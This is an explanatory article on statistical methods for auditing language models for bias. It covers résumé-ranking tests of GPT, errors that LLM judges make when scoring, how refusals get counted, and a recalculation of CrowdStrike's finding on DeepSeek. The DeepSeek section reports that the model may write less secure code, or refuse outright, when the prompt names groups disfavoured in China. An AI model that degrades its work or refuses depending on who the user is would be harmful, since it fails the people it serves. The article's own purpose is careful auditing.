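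The 48,000 scores collected by Armstrong and colleagues measure very precisely the gaps between groups in how GPT-3.5 rated their ten résumés. For a claim about résumés in general, the sample is only those ten, and repeating each combination 500 times instead of 50 wouldn't make it larger.

Mixed models can also show where more data would help. Two tasks in one of the benchmarks had nearly the same average score, about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the language models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the language models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. An evaluator with money left over would gain more from writing new questions for the first task and from repeating the existing questions for the second.

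### Two billion scores, 984 politicians

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) faced the problem on an extreme scale in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote roughly 12,300 sentences with a blank for a name, such as one about undisclosed business ties, and filled the blanks with the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries or 1,200 companies. Sixteen models with downloadable weights then classified every sentence in three languages and with four versions of the prompt. Each sentence had enough information to determine the right label without the name, so the name shouldn't have affected the label.

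This produced 1.9 billion scores. With that many, a test that treated every score as independent would declare almost any difference significant, however trivial. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore averaged all the scores for each politician, country or company before testing anything. Every politician had 796,800 scores, and these became one number. A comparison of left-wing and right-wing politicians thus has a sample size in the hundreds. (The paper gives two totals for its data, 1,906,780,800 and 1,905,984,000. They differ by exactly one politician's worth of scores.)

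The differences remained significant. Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. Even after averaging, politicians are not fully independent of one another, because members of the same party share a reputation. The effective sample size is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the number of politicians.

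Averaging also changes the meaning of the effect size. Elbouanani and colleagues report a left-right difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. But those are standard deviations of the politicians' averages, which vary little because each is based on many scores. The scores themselves are also in standard deviations, calculated across all politicians for each sentence, and on that scale the difference is only 0.09. The 0.96 alone would mislead readers, because the bias is consistent but small on any one sentence.

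Résumé audits can use the same approach on a smaller scale. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave each résumé eight different names, which form 28 possible pairs. It used the pairs to calculate measures such as the spread of one résumé's scores, but counted each group of eight as one observation. Counting every pair separately would have made the sample look 28 times larger with the same number of résumés.

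### How many comparisons the auditor made

An unbiased model has a 5% chance of failing any one test at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Audits quickly reach this many tests because they test combinations of group, job, model and wording.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared six groups across three types of job, which meant 18 comparisons within each model, so it required a p-value below 0.0028. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits an audit that searches broadly for problems to investigate later.

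Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the smallest effect an audit can reliably detect with a given sample size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, compared 37 models with one another, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 observations per comparison, the minimum detectable effect was 0.28 standard deviations for a single test and 0.48 after correction. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after correction would have required nearly three times as many observations.

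Another part of that audit changed details of the simulated respondents. Changing education had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations, above the 0.50 that those tests could reliably detect after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing gender had an effect of 0.12, which was too small to detect reliably even without the correction. The audit rightly describes the gender result as an indication of direction only.

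Correcting for multiple comparisons protects a developer from false accusations but makes a real bias easier to miss. A company could add unnecessary comparisons until a troublesome result was no longer significant. Auditors should therefore publish the uncorrected estimate and interval for every comparison next to the corrected verdict. Equivalence tests don't have this problem in the same way, because an auditor who claims that no group differs by more than the margin has to show that every comparison passes, and adding comparisons makes this harder.

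Each early look at the results also counts as a comparison. An auditor who checks after every hundred answers and stops at the first significant gap will find one far more than 5% of the time, even when no real gap exists. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, tested in stages. It divided the 5% allowance for false positives among the stages in advance and corrected for the number of biases it tested.

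The audit detected 52 biases of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of prompts to test for each. The smallest came from tests with more pairs or a more lenient correction for multiple comparisons. The list therefore reflects sample size as well as the models' behaviour, and a bias missing from it may have been too small to detect.

For 17 of the 52 findings, the published confidence interval includes zero even though the significance test found a difference. This is probably because the intervals come from a formula for two separate samples, while the test accounted for the pairing. If so, the intervals are too wide and the findings may be sound, but readers who look only at the intervals will doubt a third of them.

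No correction for multiple comparisons works unless the auditor reports how many comparisons were made. Three significant gaps out of 60 is what chance would produce, while three out of three is strong evidence, and readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the three gaps. Brookings reports that its audit of résumé searches ran 27 tests across three models and nine occupations. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* also separates its primary tests, which it corrected, from its exploratory ones, for which it reports p-values labeled as uncorrected.

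### Bloomberg's résumé test and its critic

In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's GPT discriminated by name when ranking résumés. Its journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti used GPT-4 to help write eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. They prepared 800 names, 100 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They then gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank the eight candidates. They did this about 1,000 times per job, with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

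An unbiased model would put each group first about 12.5% of the time. For a financial analyst job, GPT-3.5 put Asian women's names first 17.2% of the time and Black men's names first 7.6% of the time, according to Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024). The direction of the bias changed with the job. Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, which covers the same investigation, notes that GPT favored women's names for a human resources job.

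OpenAI replied that out-of-the-box results might not reflect how customers use its models, and that businesses could remove names before submitting résumés, as ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace* reports. Neither point disputes the numbers. (ZDNET describes the test at one point as a ranking of 1,000 résumés. There were eight per job, ranked 1,000 times, which is a much narrower sample.)

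Bloomberg also published its data and code, which few news organisations do. The repository, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), contains the names, résumés and job descriptions, and the rankings sorted by model, job and date. This allowed an outsider to check the work within weeks.

The outsider was Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews for software engineers. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, objected that Bloomberg hadn't tested whether its differences could be due to chance. She applied a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with the expected ones:

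χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, the expected count is 125 each. For an unbiased model, the total exceeds 14.07 only 5% of the time. She published these p-values:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

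Lerner's own table contradicts her opening claim that there was "no evidence of racial bias in Bloomberg's data set". GPT-3.5 has p-values of practically zero for two of the four jobs, and both results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight tests. The financial analyst result is easy to confirm from the published percentages. Counts of 172 and 76 alone contribute 36.9 to the chi-squared statistic, and an unbiased model would produce a value that large about five times in a million.

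The test also cannot separate racial bias from gender bias. It compares eight combinations of race and gender, so a preference for women alone could make the result significant. That may explain much of the HR result, since Bloomberg found that GPT rarely put men's names first for that job. For financial analysts, race clearly played a part. ZDNET reports that Asian men's and women's names together received 32% of first places, compared with an expected 25%, a difference of about five standard errors.

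### The missing count for software engineers

The numbers for software engineers are inconsistent. Bloomberg wrote that GPT ranked Black women's names first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group's names. The best-performing group must have come first about 17.2% of the time (0.11 / 0.64). In 1,000 rankings, that would be 110 first places for Black women's names and 172 for the best-performing group's.

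The chi-squared total is lowest if the other six groups divided the remaining 718 equally, and even then it is 20.8, with a p-value of 0.004. If both published percentages were rounded in the most favourable way, the p-value could reach 0.035. Lerner reports 0.47 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 she gives 0.17 in her table and 0.24 in her text, without explaining the difference.

Lerner adds, correctly, that an unbiased sorter often puts some group first just 11% of the time. This would happen in about half of all such experiments. The surprising figure is 172, because an unbiased sorter would put any group first 172 times or more in fewer than one experiment in ten thousand.

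Bloomberg's percentages and Lerner's p-values therefore can't both describe the same 1,000 rankings. There may have been only about 300 rankings, Bloomberg may have calculated the 36% in some other way, or one side may have made a mistake. Eight counts would settle the question, and Bloomberg's repository has a file for them, performance_ranking.csv. Lerner wrote that she had asked Bloomberg to clarify its findings before she published, and that she would retract her criticism if she had missed something. Bloomberg doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

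The GPT-4 results are a good example of an inconclusive audit. None of the four is significant, and combining them by Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.11. But with 1,000 rankings, the test would usually detect bias against one group only if that group's share of first places fell from 12.5% to about 8.5%. It would probably miss a group losing a fifth of its first places. Lerner's headline says that ChatGPT "isn't racist", although she concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have shown a bias.

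Both sides also treated the rankings as independent. With 100 names per group, each name appeared about ten times per job. If GPT-3.5 strongly favoured a few names, the effective sample was smaller than 1,000. This could hardly explain the financial analyst result, but it would weaken a borderline one. Each job also had only one posting and one set of eight résumés, so a conclusion about how GPT treats software engineers in general would rest on a single job posting.

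### The four-fifths rule

Bloomberg wrote, in a passage quoted by FlowingData, that GPT-3.5's preferences "would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination against protected groups". The best-known such benchmark in the United States is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which treats a selection process as suspect if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio is 0.44 (7.6 / 17.2) for the financial analyst job and, based on Bloomberg's percentages, 0.64 for software engineers.

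With eight groups and 1,000 rankings, however, an unbiased sorter would fail this test more often than not. The expected number of first places is 125 for every group, but by chance the lowest group will typically have about 109 and the highest about 141, a ratio of 0.77. Under a normal approximation, the ratio falls below 0.8 in about 65% of experiments. An auditor would need about 3,000 rankings per job to reduce that failure rate to 5%.

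In a test of this size, failing the four-fifths rule was therefore not evidence of bias by itself. The size of the failure still matters, because chance would produce a ratio as low as 0.64 only about 1% of the time and one as low as 0.44 almost never.

The rule can also miss large gaps. If a model accepts 97% of one group and 78% of another, the ratio is 0.804 and the model passes, although it rejects the second group about seven times as often. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point preference for White names gives a ratio of about 0.98, which passes easily, yet the preference is highly statistically significant. An audit should report the selection rates, their ratio and a significance test, because the ratio shows only whether a gap is large by one convention, while the test assesses whether chance could explain it.

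A Stanford study described in Fortune (2026) used both criteria to assess a hiring algorithm from the assessment company pymetrics. According to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a position showed adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. One commenter objected that the rule is meant to prompt an investigation and doesn't establish discrimination, which fairly describes how the Commission uses it.

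The researchers applied the criteria to each position separately, and 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Pooling all the positions had hidden this, because an advantage in one job can cancel out a disadvantage in another. But testing many positions separately brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. Even a fair algorithm would fail at some positions by chance, and comparing each group with whichever group did best makes such failures more common. The 10.62% needs to be compared with the share of positions at which a fair algorithm would fail.

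## Scoring the answers and counting refusals

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for mistakes in scoring the answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how to treat Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, for example whether to help them with housing. They used a program to find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but at first it recognised only straight apostrophes. Twenty of Llama 3.1's refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, had curly apostrophes, so the program counted them as ordinary answers. With this error, Llama appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. After the researchers corrected the program, the figure was 1.76.

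### From raw text to a number

An answer goes through four steps before it becomes part of a result, and the auditor has something to publish at each:

| Step | What the auditor does | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Finds the choice, number or refusal in the text | The program or search phrases, and the number of unreadable answers |
| Scoring rule | Decides what counts as biased, favourable or evasive | The full rubric, with borderline examples |
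| Rating | Has people or a model judge apply the rule | The raters' instructions, or the judge's prompt, snapshot and settings; the human-checked sample; the agreement between raters |
| Aggregation | Combines the scores into one figure per group | The formula, the treatment of refusals, and every score next to its raw answer |

Scoring answers with a word list can fail in ways that only the raw answers reveal. Kashif and colleagues ran the refusals through HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful words. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary, so every refusal counted as a match. On one set of prompts, including the refusals raised the ratio of North Korean to American scores from 0.79 to 1.18. Without the entry for "can", the ratio was 0.77.

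The result also depends on which answers the auditor scores. re:cinq collected five answers per cell and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the reasoning showed bias in two of them, the first answer and the one with the score closest to the average. In the 1,996 cells where these were different answers, the two verdicts disagreed 46% of the time. The judge found bias in 65% of the first answers and 50% of those closest to the average. re:cinq treats the disagreement as a measure of the judge's stability, but the verdicts were on different answers, so both may have been correct. Having the model judge the same answer twice would be a better test.

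Readers need to know exactly which model judged the answers, partly because models tend to favour answers from their own family. re:cinq describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the audited models in one place and as not one of them in another.

### How an accurate judge can create a gap

A model judge is cheap (re:cinq estimated about $31 for its whole audit), and researchers usually cite a single accuracy figure to justify using one. That figure can be high even if the judge's errors produced the audit's result.

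Suppose a model writes 1,000 reference letters for men and 1,000 for women, and exactly 200 letters in each set contain a stereotype. The auditor has a judge flag the stereotyped letters:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped letters flagged (of 200) | 190 | 190 |
| Clean letters wrongly flagged (of 800) | 40 | 140 |
| All letters flagged (of 1,000) | 230 | 330 |
| Judge's accuracy | 95% | 85% |

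The judge labels 1,800 of the 2,000 letters correctly, an accuracy of 90%. But the audit reports stereotypes in 23% of men's letters and 33% of women's, a ten-point gap, even though the true rates are equal.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula:

measured gap = true gap + (*b*₁ − *b*₂), where *b* = *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*

For each group, *p* is the true rate, *α* the share of clean answers that the judge wrongly flags, and *β* the share of biased answers that it misses. In the example, *b* is 0.13 for women and 0.03 for men, and the difference is the false gap. If *α* and *β* are the same for both groups, the judge can't create a false gap, but it shrinks a real one to (1 − *α* − *β*) of its size.

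A less accurate judge can therefore distort an estimate less than a more accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0 and three imaginary annotators. One was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, which reduced the estimated effect to 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but each missed side effects mainly in one group of patients. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

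Accuracy is even less informative when bias is rare. If 5% of answers are biased, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

### Judges that err more on one group

Uneven errors of this kind also occur in practice. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had four models classify statements as hateful or not. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn, so that only the group changed. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements.

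Yet one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups; the difference for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic made no statistically significant difference. If an auditor used Hy4 to count hateful sentences in another model's output, the count would understate that model's hostility to women.

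The differences in false alarms between groups came mostly from the makeup of the test suite. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its thirteen false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. To find out whether a judge treats groups differently, an auditor has to give it the same sentences with only the group changed.

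Judges can share a bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from across the political spectrum and checked them on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer. The judges agreed closely, but they penalised the right-leaning answer strongly and placed the balanced one left of centre. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes improve accuracy less than they would if the judges were independent, and that mixing model families doesn't solve the problem.

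Two papers report more reassuring results. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared models' labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found no significant difference in error rates in any of 21 tests after correction. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models' agreement with people depended mainly on how much people disagreed among themselves. Both papers examined whose opinions the models share, but Wang and Song varied whom the text was about, which is closer to what a judge in a bias audit has to handle.

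### Checking and correcting a judge

Auditors usually check a judge by having people score a sample of the same answers. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people rated the political slant of 100 answers, and their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with the judges' scores. This correlation is respectable for a subjective task, but it doesn't show whether the judges erred equally on left-leaning and right-leaning answers.

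Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false alarm rates requires about 292 clean answers per condition. Crayton's own study compared how different follow-up prompts affected models' claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer wrongly flagged one of 38 clean answers under one prompt and seven of 21 under another, but these samples are too small to establish a difference.

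A direct comparison on 300 matched cases was more informative. One gap fell from 9.3 points under the automatic scorer to 2.3 under a different model's labels, a reduction of 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Crayton had no human labels, so the result shows that the choice of scorer can change the measured gap, but not which scorer was right.

With enough human-checked answers, an auditor can correct the judge's figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that becomes, in the notation used here,

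corrected rate = (flagged rate − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

The auditor has to apply the correction to each group separately, using that group's own error rates. In the reference letter example, this gives the true rate of 20% for both men and women. Using error rates pooled over both groups gives 14% and 26%, which widens the false gap from ten points to twelve.

The interval also has to include the uncertainty about *α* and *β*, which doesn't shrink when the judge scores more answers. Crayton corrected another gap using 48 checked answers per condition and got 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

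Another safeguard is to hide the group from the judge. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to analyse invented violations of international law, each described twice with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of answers from 0 (even-handed) to 15. The researchers ran the judge with the answers in both orders, repeated the scoring with a second judge, and had both judges rescore some pairs with the country names masked.

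Masking lowered Claude's scores for rival countries by 0.20 points more than its scores for fictional ones. This difference is small compared with Qwen3.5-122B's gap of 2.11 points between rival countries and controls, but less so compared with Gemma-4-31B's gap of 0.50. The second judge gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the models almost identically, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

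Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.75 with each other and 0.50 with Claude. Half of the pairs were deliberately difficult; on the other half, chosen at random, the two people's agreement was 0.81 with each other and 0.69 with Claude. Abboud and colleagues released the judge's prompt, the raw answers and all the human and automatic scores, so others can check whether Claude's errors favour particular countries.

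### Refusals, ties and evasive answers

A model may decline to answer, call two candidates equal, or hedge. A tie between identical résumés is a correct answer, and the models tested by Vohra and Ravikiran gave it every time, whereas a refusal may deny someone a service. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the judge's instructions assigned the label "EQUAL" to both identical outcomes and refusals to differentiate, so the label alone can't show whether a model was fair or unhelpful.

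Many auditors drop refusals before calculating anything, which changes the denominator. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants from each of three groups:

| Group | Yes | No | Refused | Yes, share of answers | Yes, share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 450 | 100 | 50% | 45% |
| B | 300 | 300 | 400 | 50% | 30% |
| C | 300 | 600 | 100 | 33% | 30% |

Excluding refusals makes groups A and B look equal, although A gets 50% more interviews. It also makes groups B and C appear 17 points apart, although they get the same number of interviews. The last column is the relevant one if a refusal means that nobody calls the applicant, but the other column is a better measure of the model's influence if a recruiter reads the refused applications.

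Putting refusals back and scoring them like any other answer doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans on one set of questions. Most of the scoring methods that could tell biased from unbiased answers treated a polite refusal as unbiased. Including the refusals therefore made the group that Llama refused more often look *better* treated. An auditor has to count refusals as a separate outcome. (The other two models never refused, and Llama may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea.)

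Whether a refusal harms a group depends on the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write demeaning texts about 41 groups. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French, so in this case the refusals protected Mexicans. Khorramrouz and Levy also counted partial refusals, in which the model objects but writes the text anyway, because a yes-or-no count would have hidden them.

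Refusing everyone equally can also make a model look fair. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score on rival countries in *Poli-Bias*, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Qwen3.5-122B often rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, and excluding pairs with refusals lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.56. Both scores are useful because the higher one includes unequal willingness to answer, while the lower one describes only the answers.

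### The mathematics award

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) is a good test of how exclusions can affect a finding. Each prompt showed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 two students' marked answers to the same 20 mathematics questions and asked which student should receive an award. The students had equal total scores, but one had a name common among White women, such as Susan, and the other a name common among Black women, such as Latoya. Each model received 2,000 prompts, with the names and answer sheets swapped so that neither group had an advantage.

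| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Black student | 1,061 | 291 |
| Chose the White student | 535 | 276 |
| Chose neither | 404 | 1,433 |
| Gap as a share of choices (points) | 33.0 | 2.6 |
| Gap as a share of all prompts (points) | 26.3 | 0.75 |

The published test excluded the equivocal answers. On that basis, GPT-3.5 favoured Black students in 1,061 of 1,596 choices (66.5%), and GPT-4 in 291 of 567 (51.3%, p = 0.557). GPT-3.5's preference is large whether or not the equivocal answers count. GPT-4's result supports less than the paper's conclusion that the model appears to have made this judgement without bias. The 95% interval around 51.3% runs from about 47% to 55%, so GPT-4 might favour Black students by eleven points when it chooses, or White students by about six. (This treats the choices as independent, although the prompts reuse 25 pairs of names.)

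Counting all 2,000 prompts gives a gap of 0.75 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.1, so a teacher who accepts "neither" as an answer is unlikely to see much bias from GPT-4. The audit provides little evidence about what would happen if the teacher insisted on a name, because Black students could have won anywhere from 15% to 86% of the awards, depending on how GPT-4 would have decided the 1,433 cases it declined.

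Declining was arguably the right answer, since the totals were equal. When both students had perfect scores, GPT-4 declined all 500 times, while GPT-3.5 chose someone 266 times. These excluded answers are better evidence of GPT-4's fairness than the p-value. Excluding them also means the two percentages describe different sets of prompts. A fairer comparison would use only prompts on which both models made a choice, but that requires the raw answers, which are available only on request.

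GPT-3.5's result depends on which answer is scored. When the researcher asked it to explain its choices, it withdrew more than 90% of them and answered that it couldn't choose. Scoring the final answers would have produced mostly ties. Only the researcher classified these explanations, so there is no inter-rater agreement figure for them.

For every group, an auditor should report the number of prompts, usable answers, refusals, ties, unreadable replies and other exclusions, and give the main result both with and without the excluded answers. Where a prompt compares two people, as in the mathematics audit, a refusal can't be assigned to either group, so the auditor should report these counts for each pair of names. Totals for a whole model are not enough, because they don't show which group the missing answers came from. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) drops refusals and unreadable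 answers and publishes their number for each model and test, but not for each group.

A reporting template in *Position* (2026) keeps refusals in the results and, as an illustration, flags any model whose refusal rates differ by more than ten percentage points between groups. Llama 3.1's rates for North Koreans and Americans differed by 38 percentage points on one set of questions and 42 on the other.

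## A disputed audit recalculated: DeepSeek's code and political trigger words

On 16 September 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's model often refused to help programmers working for groups the Chinese government disfavours, or gave them code with serious security flaws. The American security company CrowdStrike ran the tests and shared the findings exclusively with the newspaper, according to OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors*. CrowdStrike described its method nine weeks later, on 20 November, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

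Most later coverage repeated a figure about Tibet. When CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1 that it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers contained severe vulnerabilities, compared with a baseline of 19%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%. The September reports contained a better comparison, which removes nearly half of the increase, and chance could explain the rest.

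### What CrowdStrike disclosed, and when

| | September press reports | CrowdStrike's post of 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "DeepSeek" | DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, run from the downloadable weights |
| Wordings | A few examples | All 121 implied by a list, with 12 organisations' names withheld |
| Coding tasks | None | Examples, but not the list of 50 |
| Share of flawed code | Industrial control system: 22.8%; the same for the Islamic State: 42.1% | No trigger words: 19%; industrial control system in Tibet: 27.2% |
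| Refusals | Islamic State: 61%; Falun Gong: 45% | Falun Gong: 45% |
| Scoring | Not described | A model judge with a five-point scale and a human check, but not the judge's name or prompt |
| Intervals and p-values | None | None, though it calls some results statistically significant |
| Raw answers | None | Screenshots of examples |

Neither release alone lets readers isolate the effect of Tibet. The September release gave a rate for industrial control systems but none for Tibet. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, wrote only that requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. A rate for Tibet appeared in November, but that release omitted the 22.8% rate for industrial control systems.

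CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have released any more data since. Stefan Stein, who manages its data science team, discussed the method in a podcast, *Prompted to Fail* (2025), but no data came with it. DeepSeek hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, and it doesn't seem to have replied publicly since.

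### Fifty tasks and 121 wordings

CrowdStrike designed the test sensibly. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. It kept the tasks fixed and varied only the system message, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". To this it added a context ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), both, or neither. The additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

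CrowdStrike combined 121 wordings with 50 tasks to make 6,050 prompts. It sent each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model and 250 per wording. It ran the weights itself to avoid any filters that DeepSeek adds to its app or API.

CrowdStrike lists the additions but doesn't explain how it combined them. The list contains 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two categories. This suggests that CrowdStrike paired every general context with every place or group and used the named organisations alone, which would give 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 combinations.

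### How much of the increase is due to Tibet?

The 19% baseline comes from prompts with no trigger words, whereas the Tibet prompt mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. A proper control would keep the industrial control system and remove only Tibet. The September figure of 22.8% appears to come from such a control.

| System message | Flawed answers | Count, if out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
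| No context, no place | 19% | 47 or 48 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | no whole number fits |

The rate therefore rises by 3.8 points when the baseline prompt adds the industrial control system and by another 4.4 when it also adds Tibet, for a total of 8.2. Relative to the 22.8% rate without Tibet, the increase is 19%, not almost 50%.

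A gap of 4.4 points is also small for a sample of this size. With 250 answers per wording, its confidence interval runs from about −3 to +12 points (p = 0.26), so mentioning Tibet may make no difference or may raise the rate by half. A sample this size would usually detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Detecting a gap of 4.4 points reliably would take around 1,500 answers per wording.

The evidence looks stronger against the 19% baseline. If that baseline also comes from 250 answers, the gap of 8.2 points has a confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points and a p-value of about 0.03. CrowdStrike may instead have pooled every general context that names no place, which would give a baseline of 3,000 answers and a p-value of about 0.005.

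But the Tibet prompt is one of 120 wordings that CrowdStrike could have compared with the baseline. If none of them had any effect, about six would still differ from it significantly at the 5% level, and the worst of the 120 would typically have a rate of around 25%. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0004, and both versions of the calculation give values well above that. Counting only the 72 wordings that mention a place or group sensitive in China raises the threshold to 0.0007, but the result is still not significant.

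CrowdStrike reports that "several" additions produced significant deviations from the baseline. It doesn't say how many or mention a correction for multiple comparisons, so readers can't compare the count with the six expected by chance.

### What the recalculation assumes

These calculations assume that the 22.8% and the 27.2% come from the same run and were scored the same way. Both figures are multiples of 0.4%, as any rate based on 250 answers must be, which weakly supports the assumption. Two unrelated percentages with one decimal place would both be multiples of 0.4% about one time in sixteen. CrowdStrike could still have rescored its answers, or changed its definition of a flaw, between September and November.

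It is also not entirely clear from the September reports what the 22.8% covers. The Washington Post introduced it as the rate for requests about industrial control systems, then contrasted it with "the same request" for the Islamic State, which suggests that the first request named no place or group. If the figure was instead an average over all industrial control prompts, including those for Tibet and the Islamic State, the rate for prompts that named no place or group was probably lower, and the gap between that rate and Tibet's larger. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* treated it as the rate for standard responses in general, which doesn't fit the 19% that CrowdStrike published later.

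Refusals shouldn't affect the Tibet comparison, because according to the newspaper, DeepSeek flatly refused only requests for the Islamic State and Falun Gong. They do seem to affect the 42.1% for the Islamic State. That figure can't come from 250 answers, but it fits 40 flawed answers out of 95, and a 61% refusal rate would leave about that many answers from 250 requests.

On that reading, the Islamic State prompt raised the rate by 19 points, with an interval of about 8 to 30. This is the best published evidence that the system message can affect the security of DeepSeek's code. But it isn't evidence about Chinese politics, because the Islamic State has little support anywhere and Western models also refuse to work for it. The tasks DeepSeek didn't refuse may also have been ones on which it makes more mistakes.

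Finally, the calculations treat all 250 answers as independent, although they came from 50 tasks, each run five times. As with repeated scores for the same résumés, the true interval could be narrower or wider than the one given here, and finding out which would require the results for each task.

### What the full data could have shown

CrowdStrike probably already has the data for a much better test. If the 121 wordings combine as the list suggests, twelve of them mention Tibet, giving 3,000 answers per model, and the same twelve contexts without a place give another 3,000. Comparing these two sets would remove the effect of industrial control systems, because both contain the same contexts in equal numbers. If the answers were independent, the test would usually detect a difference of about three points. Only eight such comparisons would be possible, one for each place or group, so correcting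 for multiple comparisons would reduce statistical power only slightly.

CrowdStrike writes that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet lead to significantly less secure code. This claim may well rest on the pooled comparison. If so, the finding is stronger than the example used to illustrate it. Readers could have checked this if CrowdStrike had published a table with 121 rows.

The same table could have served as a placebo test. It includes the USA, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's most secure code was for American projects. If that is right, mentioning a place does not in itself make the code less secure. But language models have far more training data about America than about Tibet, and the list includes no obscure region without political significance in China. Two readers' comments on Slashdot offer reasonable ideas for a control. One suggests that any irrelevant detail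 can distract a model while it reasons, and the other wonders how well Western models would code for Scientologists.

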